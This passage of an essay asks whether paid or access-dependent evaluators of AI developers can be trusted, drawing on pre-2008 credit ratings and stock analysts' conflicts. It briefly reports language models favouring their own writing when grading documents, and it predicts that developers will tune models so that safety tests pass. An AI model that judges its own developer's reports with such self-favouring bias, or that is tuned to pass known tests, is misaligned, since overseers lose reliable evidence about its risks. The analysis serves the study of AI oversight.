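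A critic that takes no money from developers can still have ties to them. According to the same blog post, SaferAI's main funder is Jaan Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, and Anthropic consistently comes top of SaferAI's ratings. Tallinn also co-founded FLI. None of this shows that the grades are wrong, and the post also reports that SaferAI has repeatedly lowered Anthropic's score, from 2.2 out of 5 to the equivalent of 1.7. FLI could equally be biased against developers, because it campaigns for much tighter limits on AI. Since the documents are public, a sceptic can regrade them, which would be a better test of the grades than arguing about funding.

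Journalists and bloggers read the same record faster, without a fixed scoring scheme. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026) compared archived copies of OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra. In the early copies, the model's hallucination rate (how often it made things up) was 4.2%. By 5:20 that afternoon it was 2%, and the figure for an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had dropped from 12.2% to 9.4%. The changes made Astra look almost five times as reliable as Sol, up from about three times. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers reflected its best estimate of performance. That may be true, but a customer who saw only the final page would not have known that the figures had changed.

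In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) went through OpenAI's system card section by section within days of the models' release, skipping whatever looked as he expected and concentrating on what was new. This saves readers a lot of time, but they depend on one person's sense of what is surprising. Readers who pay for such writing are like the investors who paid credit rating agencies before the agencies began charging the companies they rated.

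Public critics can notice that a number has changed or that a conclusion doesn't follow from the evidence. But they can't learn from reading a disclosure what the developer left out of it, such as a test or a week when a monitor was switched off.

### Should silence count as failure?

Critics therefore have to decide how to treat gaps in what developers disclose. The Google DeepMind employees who doubted AI Lab Watch's low mark for the company's security presumably knew more about its defences than the graders did.

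Suppose a grader scores companies' security out of 10. Company A's security deserves a 9, but the company publishes nothing about it. Company B's security deserves a 4, and the company documents it fully. If the grader gives silent companies a zero, B beats A, and a customer who trusts the ranking picks the less secure company. If the grader instead gives silent companies a best guess of 6, Company C, whose security deserves a 2, gains four points by publishing nothing, and B could raise its score from 4 to 6 by no longer publishing.

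Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each set out the economic argument for the harsh rule in 1981. If readers assume the worst of every silent company, the best one will disclose to stand out. The best of the rest then has the same reason to disclose, and so on until only the worst stays silent. But the argument assumes that disclosure has no downside for the company and that readers can trust it. A detailed account of a company's security is useful to thieves, so even a company with excellent defences has a good reason to say little.

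Readers also tend to judge withheld information too generously. In laboratory experiments by Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin (2021), people with bad scores often hid them, and others guessed those scores too high. A grader who leaves a blank where a company disclosed nothing, and trusts readers to draw their own conclusions, will probably help the companies with the most to hide.

A public grader's best option is probably to publish two marks, one for what the company has shown and one for the grader's estimate of the truth, given as a range. Company A might get a 0 for disclosure and "probably 5 to 9" for security. The league table would be less striking, but a hospital could use it, and Google's staff would have less reason to object.

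Insurers can get information from a reluctant developer more easily than public critics can. Weil expects them to charge more when a risk is hard to assess, so a developer that disclosed nothing would pay extra until it gave the insurer a reason to lower the price. It could share that information in confidence, which it can't do with a critic who relies only on public evidence.

### AI models as readers

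Many people who receive a hundred-page system card will ask an AI model what it means. A model can read the whole document in seconds, compare it with the previous version and list every figure that changed. It is less clear that a model can judge whether the evidence supports the conclusion.

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested something close to this at Anthropic in August. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write proposals for AI safety research and asked experienced researchers to score them, first alone and then again after discussing their disagreements in pairs. Baig and colleagues kept only the 92 pairs of proposals where the researcher was strongly confident and the scores differed by at least two points out of five. The best model, Claude Fable 5, picked the experts' choice 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for human researchers.

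Guessing would be right half the time, and with only 92 pairs, each model's score could be off by about ten percentage points, so Fable 5 may have done little better than guessing. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the best models on general tests of how well AI agents carry out tasks.

There are reasons to treat this result cautiously. A commenter on *TASTE* calculated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and noted that Fable 5 apparently wrote very little before answering and could not search the web. The human figure also depends on the method, rising to 83% on the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals. And choosing a promising project is a different task from finding a gap in a risk report. The *TASTE* results don't show that models read system cards poorly, but there is no good evidence yet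 that they read them reliably, and a hospital administrator could not easily tell a sound answer from a merely fluent one.

People may also ask a model to assess documents from the company that trained it. For example, a customer may ask Claude, which Anthropic trains, whether Anthropic's risk report is convincing. Claude's answer could be biased even if nobody at Anthropic intended it. Arjun Panickssery and colleagues (2024) found that language models tended to rate their own summaries above those of other models and of people, and that the preference was stronger in models that were better at recognising their own writing. Developers now use models to help write their documents, so a model may well be grading prose much like its own. Its opinion is worth even less if the report is about whether that same model deceives people.

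A customer can ask a rival's model instead, but that model might be biased in the other direction, and models trained on similar data may miss the same flaws. Researchers could measure the bias fairly easily by giving several developers' models the same risk report, once under the real company's name and once under a competitor's, and checking whether their assessments changed.

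## Does payment by the assessed party distort the verdict? Credit ratings before 2008

Under the main proposals for licensed AI verifiers, a developer would choose and pay its own assessor. Credit rating agencies have worked this way since the 1970s. They are a good test of the arrangement because ratings are forecasts that can be checked against later events, and because economists have compared the ratings implied by one agency's model with those the agency published.

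### What a rating does and who pays for it

A credit rating is an opinion on how likely a borrower is to repay. S&P and Fitch use a scale that runs from AAA, the safest, to D, for a borrower that has defaulted, and Moody's uses a close equivalent. Most grades come in plus, plain and minus versions, and each step on the scale is called a notch. Bonds rated BBB− or better count as investment grade, and the rest are speculative, or junk. Ratings save thousands of investors from each studying the same accounts. A borrower with a better rating pays less interest.

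For their first six decades, the agencies sold ratings to investors, an arrangement known as subscriber-pays. Moody's began charging issuers, the companies and governments that sell the bonds, in 1970, and S&P followed in 1974. One common explanation is that photocopiers let one subscriber cheaply copy the ratings for everyone else, which made selling them to investors a poor business. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) takes this explanation from the economist Lawrence White. The bankruptcy of the Penn Central railway in 1970 probably helped too, because it made investors nervous and gave issuers a reason to pay for ratings that would reassure them.

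Regulators had meanwhile made ratings hard to avoid. In 1936 American bank regulators barred banks from buying bonds that the rating manuals classed as speculative. In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) began designating agencies whose ratings would count under its rules, and other public bodies adopted its list. *Structured debt ratings* (Efing and Hau, 2015) cites a tally of at least 44 SEC rules in which ratings played a role by June 2008. Many pension funds could buy only investment-grade bonds, and insurers had to hold more capital against bonds with lower ratings.

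Under these rules, an investor who doubted a bond's AAA rating might still need that rating to be allowed to buy the bond. An agency could therefore lose some credibility and still keep most of its customers.

### How a bank and an agency produced an AAA security

The worst failures involved collateralised debt obligations (CDOs). A CDO is a company that sells notes and uses the money to buy a pool of loans or bonds. The notes come in layers, called tranches, and losses reach the bottom layer first. If the lower layers add up to 30% of the pool, the top layer loses nothing until losses exceed 30%, so mediocre loans can support some very safe notes.

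*Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (Griffin and Tang, 2012) examines 916 CDOs issued between 1997 and 2007, using data from one of the three big agencies. The average asset in the pools was rated BB+, just below investment grade, yet about three-quarters of the average CDO was rated AAA. In a 2009 draft of the paper, Griffin and Tang describe how a deal came to have such a large AAA share.

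An investment bank chose a provisional pool and divided the notes into tranches. It had free access to the agencies' rating software, so it often knew the likely result before it asked for a rating. The agency then estimated how much the pool might lose, based on assumptions about how often the assets would default, how much investors would recover, and how much defaults would cluster. For an AAA rating, it looked for a loss that the pool had almost no chance of exceeding. Fitch's limit for that chance was 0.08% on a seven-year deal. In Griffin and Tang's example, that loss is 30% of the pool.

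The bank also simulated the deal's cash flows under dozens of combinations of interest rates, recoveries and default timing, to find the largest loss the top tranche could survive in the worst case. If that loss was 30.72%, the tranche passed, because the threshold was 30%. If it was 29%, the bank could make the tranche smaller, swap some of the assets, argue with the agency about its assumptions, or pay a small fee to leave and try another agency. Sales documents usually made the target ratings a condition of the sale, so everyone involved wanted to find a version that passed. A committee at the agency set the final rating and could depart from the model.

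This procedure allowed banks to exploit a model's mistakes even when the agency was honest. Suppose two mortgage bonds had the same rating, so the software treated them as equally safe, but one paid more interest because traders considered it riskier. A bank could fill the pool with bonds like the riskier one, earn more, and get the same result. The model could be roughly right about the average pool and still be badly wrong about the pools that banks chose to submit.

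### Pressure, shopping and honest error

A rating can be too high because the agency fears losing a client, because the issuer sought several ratings and published the highest, or because the agency's model is wrong. These causes need different remedies. Changing who pays should relieve the pressure from clients, but it would do little about a faulty model. It would stop issuers from shopping for ratings only if they also could no longer choose which one to publish.

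The causes also produce different patterns in the ratings. An agency that fears losing clients should give more generous ratings to those that bring it the most business. If issuers shop for ratings, the ratings should be least reliable where an issuer could pick one opinion from several. An honest mistake should affect large and small clients alike.

Shopping is the least intuitive of these, because it can inflate ratings even if every analyst is competent and honest. If three raters are right on average, with independent and equally spread errors, their opinions of one bond might be a notch too low, exactly right and a notch too high. An issuer that publishes only the highest shows investors a rating that is a notch too generous, even though the average of the three is correct. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the highest of three opinions exceeds the truth by an average of 3/(2√π),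 or about 0.85, standard deviations. With two raters, the average excess is 1/√π, or about 0.56.

How many notches that amounts to depends on how much the raters disagree.

| Opinions sought | Average excess if the standard deviation is half a notch | Average excess if it is two notches |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0 | 0 |
| Two | 0.28 notches | 1.13 notches |
| Three | 0.42 notches | 1.69 notches |
| Five | 0.58 notches | 2.33 notches |

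Skreta and Veldkamp (2009) use this effect to explain why ratings became inflated only in the 2000s, even though issuers had paid for them since the 1970s. They argue that securities became more complex. Agencies tend to agree about a simple bond, so an issuer gains little by seeking several ratings. When a security is hard to value, honest ratings vary more and the most favorable one is further from the truth. In the table, increasing disagreement from half a notch to two notches quadruples the inflation, even though the agencies are no less honest. Complexity also gives issuers more reason to seek extra ratings.

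An investor who knew that the issuer had asked three agencies could subtract 0.85 standard deviations to get an unbiased estimate. But issuers did not have to disclose how many agencies they had approached.

Investors can partly protect themselves by insisting on two published ratings. If the issuer asks three agencies and publishes the best two ratings, the average of those two is still about 0.42 standard deviations too high, but the lower one is the middle of the three, which is right on average. *Credit Rating Agencies* (Mandel 2020), a think-tank paper defending issuer-pays, points out that most bond buyers want ratings from several agencies and demand higher interest when a bond's rating looks biased.

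A second rating did not protect investors in CDOs. *Rating Shopping or Catering?* (Griffin, Nickerson and Tang, 2013) found that AAA tranches rated by both Moody's and S&P defaulted more often than those rated by only one, even though investors had paid extra for the second rating. If shopping had been the only problem, the tranches with a single rating should have done worst. Agencies also raised their ratings when a competitor's assumptions were more lenient, which the paper calls catering, and this made a second rating less useful as a check on the first.

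The calculation for ratings shopping also assumes that the raters' errors are independent. If half the variance in their errors comes from a shared source, such as the same history of house prices, the best of three opinions is only about 0.60 standard deviations above their average. But the shared error pushes all three in the same direction, so collecting more opinions won't reveal it.

### Why the agencies' reputations didn't protect investors

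An agency that publishes bad ratings should eventually lose investors' trust, after which issuers would have no reason to pay for its ratings. *The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2012) models when this threat is strong enough to deter inflated ratings. In the model, an agency receives an imperfect signal about whether an investment is good or bad, and the issuer pays only if it decides to publish the rating. An agency that calls a bad investment good earns a fee now but loses future business if the investment defaults. Some investors see through inflated ratings, but others trust them, which lets the issuer sell at a higher price.

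Agencies charged up to $750,000 to rate a CDO, according to *Senate Investigations Subcommittee Releases Levin-Coburn Report On the Financial Crisis* (2011). If an agency would earn that fee for an inflated rating and nothing for an honest one, and the chance of exposure is 20%, inflating pays on average unless exposure would cost the agency more than $3.75 million. In a boom, when few borrowers default, the chance of exposure might fall to 2%, and exposure would have to cost more than $37.5 million to deter the agency. The agency has even more reason to inflate if the bank brings in 20 such deals a year, because offending the bank could cost it $15 million in annual fees.

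Large clients of this kind were common. In a draft of their paper, Bolton and colleagues cite an SEC sample in which 12 banks arranged about 80% of the subprime mortgage securities.

Investors who trust ratings need not be foolish. A pension fund manager has little reason to check a rating if their pay hardly depends on results, or if the fund's rules require only that the rating be AAA. Bolton and colleagues expect more investors to be trusting in good times, when the agencies have least to fear from defaults. They also find that two agencies can serve investors worse than one, because an issuer that dislikes one agency's rating can turn to the other. Brian Clarkson, then president of Moody's, acknowledged in 2008 that "there is a lot of rating shopping that goes on".

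### What happened when S&P began charging issuers

Moody's began charging bond issuers for ratings four years before S&P did, which created a natural experiment. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011; full study published in 2012) summarises a study of corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. Both agencies rated the bonds, so Moody's ratings could serve as a benchmark for S&P's. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher on average than S&P's. After S&P began charging issuers in July 1974, its ratings rose until the two agencies' ratings no longer differed.

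The increase averaged about a fifth of a rating category. It lowered the interest rate on a bond by roughly a tenth of a percentage point, which saved the typical issuer $51,000 a year at 1974 prices. S&P's ratings rose only for bonds that were likely to bring in higher fees, or whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating.

That pattern suggests that money influenced the ratings, but a more innocent explanation is possible. Issuers give an agency confidential information when they hire it, and some companies may have deserved a higher rating once S&P knew more about them. This information could also matter most for weaker companies, which had the most to gain from a better rating. Later research on the switch gives this explanation some support, finding that the more optimistic issuer-paid ratings predicted higher profits and that issuer-paid agencies became better at predicting default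 relative to investor-paid agencies. Jiang and colleagues show convincingly that ratings rose when issuers began to pay, but it is less certain that all of the rise was inflation.

Returning to subscriber-pays would also create new conflicts, because investors benefit from a harsh rating that lowers a bond's price before they buy it, but would rather avoid a downgrade once they own it. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* reports, in a 2018 summary of the research, that people asked to rate companies leaned towards ratings that suited the client's position, though less so when the company's investors were sophisticated. Still, Jess Cornaggia and Kimberly Cornaggia (2013) found that Rapid Ratings, a subscriber-paid agency, was quicker and more accurate than Moody's.

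### Adjustments and repeat clients

Griffin and Tang come closest to observing rating inflation directly, because they could see what the agency's model had implied for each CDO. On average, the model justified an AAA rating for about 63% of a deal, but the agency gave AAA ratings to about 75%. The extra 12 percentage points cut the cushion protecting the AAA notes by about a third, from about 37% of the pool to about 25%.

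About 84% of the adjustments enlarged the AAA tranche, and they were largest for deals with the smallest AAA share under the model. In the lowest fifth of deals by that share, the model supported 42.6% and the agency added another 26.8 percentage points. In the highest fifth, the agency added almost nothing. CDOs with very different assets therefore ended up with similar amounts of AAA notes, as one would expect if the agency had started from the result issuers wanted.

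An analyst can be right to depart from a model, since they may know something it leaves out. The agencies said they considered the manager's experience, insurance and other protections, but Griffin and Tang found that such factors did not explain the adjustments. Deals with larger adjustments also suffered worse downgrades later. If the committees had been adding useful judgment, those deals should have done at least as well as the others.

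The agency was also lenient about its own standards. In about 91% of cases before April 2007, AAA notes met only the agency's default standard for AA. The 2009 draft estimates that the AAA notes would have been rated BBB on average if the agency had followed both its model and its standards.

These results show that ratings were too generous, but they don't link the generosity to particular clients. Efing and Hau made that link by measuring how much business each issuer gave each of the three agencies between 1999 and 2011, and testing whether the agencies rated their best clients' deals more favourably. To compare whole deals, they converted each tranche's rating into the extra interest that investors typically demanded at that rating, then averaged across the deal. The main analysis covers 1,404 pairings of a deal with an agency.

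Efing and Hau found that when an issuer and an agency did one standard deviation more business together, the extra interest implied by the ratings was lower by 41% of the sample average. For example, if the ratings on an average deal implied 1% in extra interest, that much more business would reduce it to about 0.59%. They controlled for the quality of the loans, the deal's protections and fixed differences between issuers, so the result doesn't simply reflect some banks consistently selling better products. The favours were larger for complex deals and during the boom of 2004 to 2006, as the theories predict.

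Causation could run the other way, with issuers taking more business to agencies that were already lenient. The result for investors is much the same, because in both cases lenient agencies get more business when issuers can choose who rates them. The sample is a more important limit, since 620 of the 672 deals were European, while the worst losses came from American mortgages.

### Did more agencies help?

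Regulators often hoped that competition would improve ratings. Becker and Milbourn were able to test this using Fitch's growth. After a series of mergers, Fitch's share of corporate bond ratings in the median industry rose from under a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007, and it grew much faster in some industries than in others.

In industries where Fitch gained more market share, Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings, and their ratings matched bond prices less closely and predicted default less accurately. In one version of the analysis, companies with junk ratings were 7.7 times as likely as investment-grade companies to default within three years when Fitch's share was low, but only 2.2 times as likely when it was high.

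Ratings shopping can't easily explain this, because Moody's and S&P rate almost every public corporate bond in the United States whether or not the issuer pays. Becker and Milbourn think that competition made a good reputation less valuable. Inaccurate ratings put an agency's future profits at risk, but the agency has less reason to avoid them if it expects rivals to take those profits anyway.

Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, challenge the finding. After controlling for unobserved differences between industries, they found no relation between Fitch's market share and the level of ratings. When S&P began rating insurance companies, which had previously had a single main rater, the ratings became more informative. Competition also seems to improve the work of stock analysts, who get feedback on their forecasts much sooner than rating agencies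 do. The evidence that competition harms ratings is therefore weaker than the evidence that agencies favour important clients. But none of this research gives much reason to expect that licensing more agencies would by itself cure a bias towards the client.

### Inside Moody's and S&P

*Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, a 2011 report by the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, contains emails and testimony showing how the pressure reached individual analysts. In 2006 a UBS banker told an S&P manager that a stricter model would "kill" S&P's business in rating home mortgages and might force UBS to use only Moody's and Fitch. Richard Michalek, a former Moody's analyst, testified that several banks had asked for someone else because he examined their deals too closely, and his former superior confirmed it. Another Moody's manager admitted removing analysts after banks complained,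 though she said she did so to protect the analysts from abuse.

Managers were also under pressure. Eric Kolchinsky, who had helped run Moody's CDO business, said everyone understood that a manager could lose their job if market share fell. In October 2007, when Moody's was downgrading CDOs every day, managers were asked in an internal email why their share of new deals had slipped to 94%.

One deal that S&P rated shows how bias can enter without anyone deciding to lie. In spring 2007 UBS was rushing to complete a CDO called Vertical ABS CDO 2007-1. S&P's analysts complained that the banker wouldn't supply information or follow their criteria, and a senior director wrote that such deals were "likely not to perform". The lowest-rated tranche then failed S&P's test by a hundredth of a percentage point, despite an analyst's repeated attempts to make it pass. A day later, the analysts found a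 mistake in their modelling that had made the test too strict. The tranche passed, and S&P gave investment-grade ratings to eight of the nine tranches. By January 2010 it had downgraded all nine to D.

The mistake may well have been real. But analysts who look for errors only when a deal fails will correct the ones that hurt the client and miss the ones that help it, so the ratings will be too high overall even if each correction is justified.

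Investigators pick the most striking emails, so the published ones can't show how common such behaviour was. Griffin and Tang note that an SEC examination of more than two million emails produced only a few embarrassing ones. The Justice Department sued S&P for fraud, and S&P settled in 2015 for $1.375 billion, so no court decided whether it had committed fraud. The emails are most useful for explaining the statistics, because they show clients threatening to leave and managers worrying about it. That makes it easier to believe that the favours Efing and Hau measured were a response to pressure.

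### What payment doesn't explain

Issuer-pays does not fully explain the failures, because ratings of ordinary corporate bonds held up much better even though companies had been paying for those for over thirty years. Daniel Covitz and Paul Harrison (2003) found that concern for reputation outweighed conflicts of interest in corporate bond ratings between 1997 and 2002.

Even among CDOs, downgrade rates differed greatly depending on the underlying assets. According to Griffin and Tang's draft, by the end of July 2009 the agencies had downgraded 78.6% of the AAA tranches of CDOs built from asset-backed securities (mostly mortgage-backed), compared with 30% for CDOs built from company loans. The agencies charged issuers for rating both kinds.

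Part of the difference is that corporate bond issuers had less power over the agencies. A listed company must publish accounts, so an agency can rate it without its help, and Moody's and S&P would do so even if the company refused to pay. A bank selling a CDO could prevent a rating by withholding information about the deal. There were also more corporate issuers, so losing one mattered less to an agency.

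Much of the rest of the difference came from errors that the agencies shared. If 100 loans each have a 5% chance of default and fail independently, the chance that more than 15 default is below one in 10,000. If they all depend on the same event, such as a national fall in house prices, the chance that all 100 default is one in 20. The agencies underestimated this dependence among mortgages, partly because their data came from years when house prices rarely fell nationwide. Many banks made the same mistake when investing their own money, so an agency paid by investors could have made it too.

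However, client pressure can keep a mistaken model in use. In 2005 an S&P research director, Frank Parisi, wrote that the agency could have released a new version of its mortgage model months earlier if it hadn't needed to "massage" the numbers to "preserve market share". The original error may have been honest, but S&P had a commercial reason to delay correcting it.

Mandel argues that even the ratings from 2006 contained useful information, because mortgage securities and CDOs with higher ratings defaulted less often over the next ten years than those with lower ones. But investors needed more than the correct order. If a third of AAA notes and nine-tenths of BBB notes defaulted, the order would be correct, but a pension fund that had bought AAA notes for safety would still be in serious trouble. According to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, the agencies downgraded to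 junk over 90% of the AAA ratings they had given to mortgage-backed securities in 2006 and 2007.

Payment by issuers probably raised ratings slightly for ordinary bonds and much more for complex deals from large repeat clients. It can't explain the full scale of the losses, which also required a shared mistake about house prices and banks that knew how to structure deals around that mistake.

### The reforms and the return of the problem

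In 2008 the three big agencies agreed with New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, to charge for reviewing mortgage securities even if the issuer didn't use the rating. Bolton and colleagues found that, in their model, upfront fees would remove the incentive to inflate ratings, but issuers could still shop for the most favorable one. They therefore propose also requiring agencies to publish every rating an issuer requests. They warn that an agency with a guaranteed fee may put less effort into accuracy, which would make oversight of its methods more important.

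The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required federal agencies to remove credit ratings from their rules and set up an SEC office to examine the rating agencies every year. Congress still let issuers pay for their own ratings and did not require a public board to assign the raters. The EU went further in one respect by requiring two ratings for many complex securities.

The European reforms seem to have reduced catering more than shopping. In *The impact of regulatory changes on rating behaviour*, an ECB working paper (2024), Nodirbek Karimov and colleagues studied 12,469 tranches of asset-backed securities issued between 1998 and 2018. They inferred from the interest investors demanded that catering had apparently disappeared after the reforms. But issuers were still shopping, according to Central Banking's article on the paper, *Credit rating agency failures continue despite EU reforms, paper finds*.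 Shopping remains possible because an issuer that must publish two ratings can still ask three agencies and drop the lowest.

Similar concerns have returned in private credit, meaning loans from investment funds and other non-bank lenders. American life insurers hold a lot of it, often with a "private letter" rating that only the issuer and its investors can see. Outsiders therefore can't criticise the rating or easily compare it with later defaults. Insurers have little reason to complain about a generous rating, because a higher rating lets them hold less capital. Since the buyer and the seller both want a high rating, the buyer's sophistication offers less protection than it would for a public bond.

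The National Association of Insurance Commissioners, which represents American state regulators, has an office that can assess bonds. For 109 privately rated securities, the agencies' ratings were on average 2.74 notches higher than the office's own grades. In October 2025 the Bank for International Settlements warned that smaller agencies may have commercial reasons to be generous and that insurers' assets could be riskier than they look. Since January 2026 the association's office has been able to challenge a rating it considers at least three notches too high.

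The gap of 2.74 notches shows that the ratings disagree, and the regulators' office could be the one that is wrong. The typical gap may also be smaller than the gap in this sample if insurers sought private ratings mainly for securities the office had marked down. Defaults over the next several years will be a better test, although by then insurers will have relied on the ratings for years.

### What to expect from AI evaluators that developers pay

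Credit ratings suggest several predictions about evaluators that work under developer-pays.

1. Evaluators will judge their largest clients more favourably than other developers with similar evidence. The difference will be small for simple measurements that outsiders can repeat, and larger for overall verdicts that depend on judgment and confidential information. The paired assessments suggested earlier, with one evaluator chosen by the developer and one assigned, would test this.

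2. Where developers can consult several evaluators and publish one opinion, the published opinions will be more favourable than the unpublished ones. The gap will be widest for risks on which competent evaluators disagree most. A public record of every assessment a developer commissions, including abandoned ones, would reveal it.

3. When evaluators depart from their own written methods, they will usually do so in the developer's favour, especially when a model would otherwise fail. They will also recheck failures more carefully than passes. Comparing first drafts with final reports would show both.

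4. Developers that know the test in advance will adjust their models or safeguards until they pass, so results will cluster just on the right side of the threshold. Such models will do worse on new tests of the same risk than their scores suggest.

5. Licensing more evaluators will not make verdicts stricter unless the people relying on them can tell good work from bad and have a reason to care.

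6. Evaluators that use the same methods and assumptions will miss the same dangers, whoever pays them. Agreement between them will therefore be weaker evidence than it appears, and a serious failure is likely to discredit many past verdicts at once.

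## Does dependence on access distort it? Stock analysts and the companies they cover

An evaluator that takes no money from developers avoids the pressure that rating agencies faced, but it still depends on developers for access. Stock analysts show the effects such dependence can have. The companies they cover don't pay for the reports and can't stop analysts from publishing them, yet analysts have strong reasons to stay on good terms with those companies.

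### What analysts do and who pays them

American listed companies file detailed financial reports every quarter, and the annual report often runs past a hundred pages. An analyst reads these filings for perhaps ten companies, usually in one industry, talks to managers, customers and suppliers, and builds a model of each company's finances. The analyst then gives investors a forecast of each company's earnings per share and a recommendation to buy, hold or sell its stock. The analysts in the studies below work for brokerages and investment banks, which give the research to clients who trade through them.

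Those clients pay for research through trading commissions and account fees, not per report. Investment banking, in which companies pay a bank to sell their shares or advise on mergers, often helps cover the cost too. The company an analyst covers may therefore be one of the bank's largest customers, or one the bank hopes to win. Michaely and Womack (1999), in *Conflict of Interest and the Credibility of Underwriter Analyst Recommendations*, report that analysts who helped bring in such business earned bonuses two to four times those of analysts who didn't. They also quote an internal Morgan Stanley memo stating a policy that "we do not make negative or controversial comments about our clients".

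Analysts also need managers to talk to them. In a survey of 365 analysts by Lawrence Brown and colleagues (2015), respondents rated private contact with managers as more useful for their forecasts than their own research or the company's latest filings. A company can end that contact at any time with little harm to itself.

Banking fees work much like the payments that rating agencies received. The evidence on access is more relevant to an evaluator that charges nothing, although many studies can't fully separate the effects of access from those of fees.

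### What investors lose when an analyst disappears

An analyst's worth is hard to measure because analysts tend to drop companies that are doing badly, so a fall in the share price after one leaves may only reflect the company's troubles. Kelly and Ljungqvist (2012), in *Testing Asymmetric-Information Asset Pricing Models*, avoided this problem by studying analysts who left for reasons unrelated to the companies they covered. Forty-three American brokerages closed their research departments between 2000 and early 2008, ending coverage in 4,429 cases.

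In Kelly and Ljungqvist's 2009 draft, the share prices of companies that lost an analyst fell by between 0.45% and 1.12% on the day, depending on the benchmark, and had not recovered a month later. For a company worth $2 billion, that would be a loss of $9 million to $22 million. Large institutions increased their holdings of these shares by about 1.4%, while small investors sold.

The closures revealed nothing new about the companies. Kelly and Ljungqvist argue that share prices fell because widely available research had put investors on a more equal footing. Without it, professionals can do the work themselves, but small investors know less than the people they trade with and will hold the shares only at a lower price. Prices fell further when the lost analyst's information had been more precise, which fits a loss of information better than a loss of favourable publicity.

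Analysts also seem to restrain managers. Tao Chen, Jarrad Harford and Chen Lin (2015) found that when brokerages closed or merged and fewer analysts covered a company, the company gave its chief executive more excess pay and was more likely to make acquisitions that destroyed value. A reform that makes analysts more honest but drives many of them away could therefore leave investors worse off.

### Recommendations from the company's own bank

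Michaely and Womack studied 391 American companies that first sold shares to the public in 1990 and 1991. Each sale had a lead underwriter, the bank that examined the company, set the price and found the buyers. Over the following year, the lead underwriters' own analysts issued 112 buy recommendations on these companies, and analysts at other firms issued 102.

The shares that underwriters' analysts recommended did much worse than those recommended by other analysts. They should have done better if the underwriters' analysts had simply known more because their bank had inspected the company from the inside.

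| Average return compared with companies of similar size | Lead underwriter's analyst | Other analysts |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days before the recommendation | −1.6% | +4.1% |
| Three days around it | +2.7% | +4.4% |
| From the recommendation to a year later | −5.3% | +13.1% |

The first row suggests that underwriters' analysts stepped in to support a client's shares when they were falling. The second suggests that investors partly discounted these analysts' advice, though the gap in that row could be due to chance. The third shows that any discount was too small. Weak research departments can't explain the result, because 12 of the 14 main banks did better with their recommendations on companies that were not their clients. Only three of all 360 recommendations were to sell, and none of those came from an underwriter.

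A more innocent explanation is that companies choose the bank whose analyst already likes them most. Patricia O'Brien, Maureen McNichols and Hsiou-wei Lin (2005) tested this by comparing how quickly analysts changed their ratings. Analysts with banking ties to a company were slower than others to downgrade it and faster to upgrade it from a hold. Sincere enthusiasm could explain a high first rating, but it explains this difference in timing less well.

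At least one academic, Spindler, has defended these analysts. He argued in *Conflict or Credibility* that securities law made companies liable for what they told investors during a share sale, so banks used favourable research to pass on good news that the companies could not safely state themselves. If that were the main effect, the underwriters' recommendations should not have trailed the others by 18 percentage points in a year.

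### How access can bias an accurate analyst

Terence Lim (2001) showed why even an analyst who cares only about accuracy might flatter a company. Suppose an analyst's forecasts typically miss by 10 cents a share without managers' help, and are too high as often as too low. With help, the typical miss would shrink to 4 cents, but managers help only analysts whose forecasts run 3 cents too high. The combined error is then √(4² + 3²), or 5 cents. Flattery has halved the error but added a bias, so a good record for accuracy doesn't prove that an analyst is impartial.

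Ke and Yu (2006) found signs that some analysts shaped their forecasts to please managers in exchange for access. These analysts started with optimistic forecasts and turned pessimistic shortly before the results came out, which let managers announce that they had beaten expectations. They made more accurate forecasts than other analysts and were less likely to lose their jobs. The benefit was greater at companies whose earnings were hard to predict, where a manager's help would be most useful. The benefit appeared whether or not the analyst's employer had an investment banking business, so banking fees can't be the whole explanation.

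Managers can also reward analysts publicly by choosing who asks questions on the conference call after results are announced. William Mayew (2008) found from transcripts that analysts with more favourable recommendations were more likely to ask a question, and that analysts who downgraded the company became less likely to. Transcripts don't show who was waiting to speak, so the pattern may arise partly because favourable analysts were keener to ask. But Lauren Cohen, Dong Lou and Christopher Malloy (2020) found that companies that called unusually often on optimistic analysts later performed worse, which is consistent with managers choosing analysts who wouldn't probe.

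### Silence in place of bad news

An analyst who dislikes a company can avoid a quarrel by not writing about it. Maureen McNichols and Patricia O'Brien (1997) studied 523 analysts at 129 brokerages, who covered 3,774 companies. Stanford Graduate School of Business' summary of the study, *The Trouble with Good News* (1997), reports that analysts started covering companies when they had good news and stopped when they had bad news, so the bad news rarely appeared even in their last report. Analysts who kept covering a company also took longer to deliver bad news, with a median wait of 127 days for a downgrade and 98 for an upgrade.

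Fear of offending managers is only one possible reason analysts favor buy recommendations. McNichols pointed out that these recommendations also bring a brokerage more trades, because any investor might act on them, whereas a recommendation to sell mostly interests people who already own the shares.

If pessimistic analysts stay silent, the published record is too favourable even if every report in it is honest. Suppose analysts' opinions of a company are normally distributed around the truth, and the most pessimistic fraction *q* of them publish nothing. The average published opinion is then too high by φ(*z*)/(1 − *q*) standard deviations, where φ(*z*) is the height of the standard normal curve at *z*, the cut-off below which analysts stay silent. The bias is 0.20 standard deviations if the most pessimistic tenth stay silent, 0.42 if a quarter do, and 0.80 if half do. Silence from half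 the analysts therefore inflates the average opinion almost as much as publishing only the best of three credit ratings inflates an issuer's rating.

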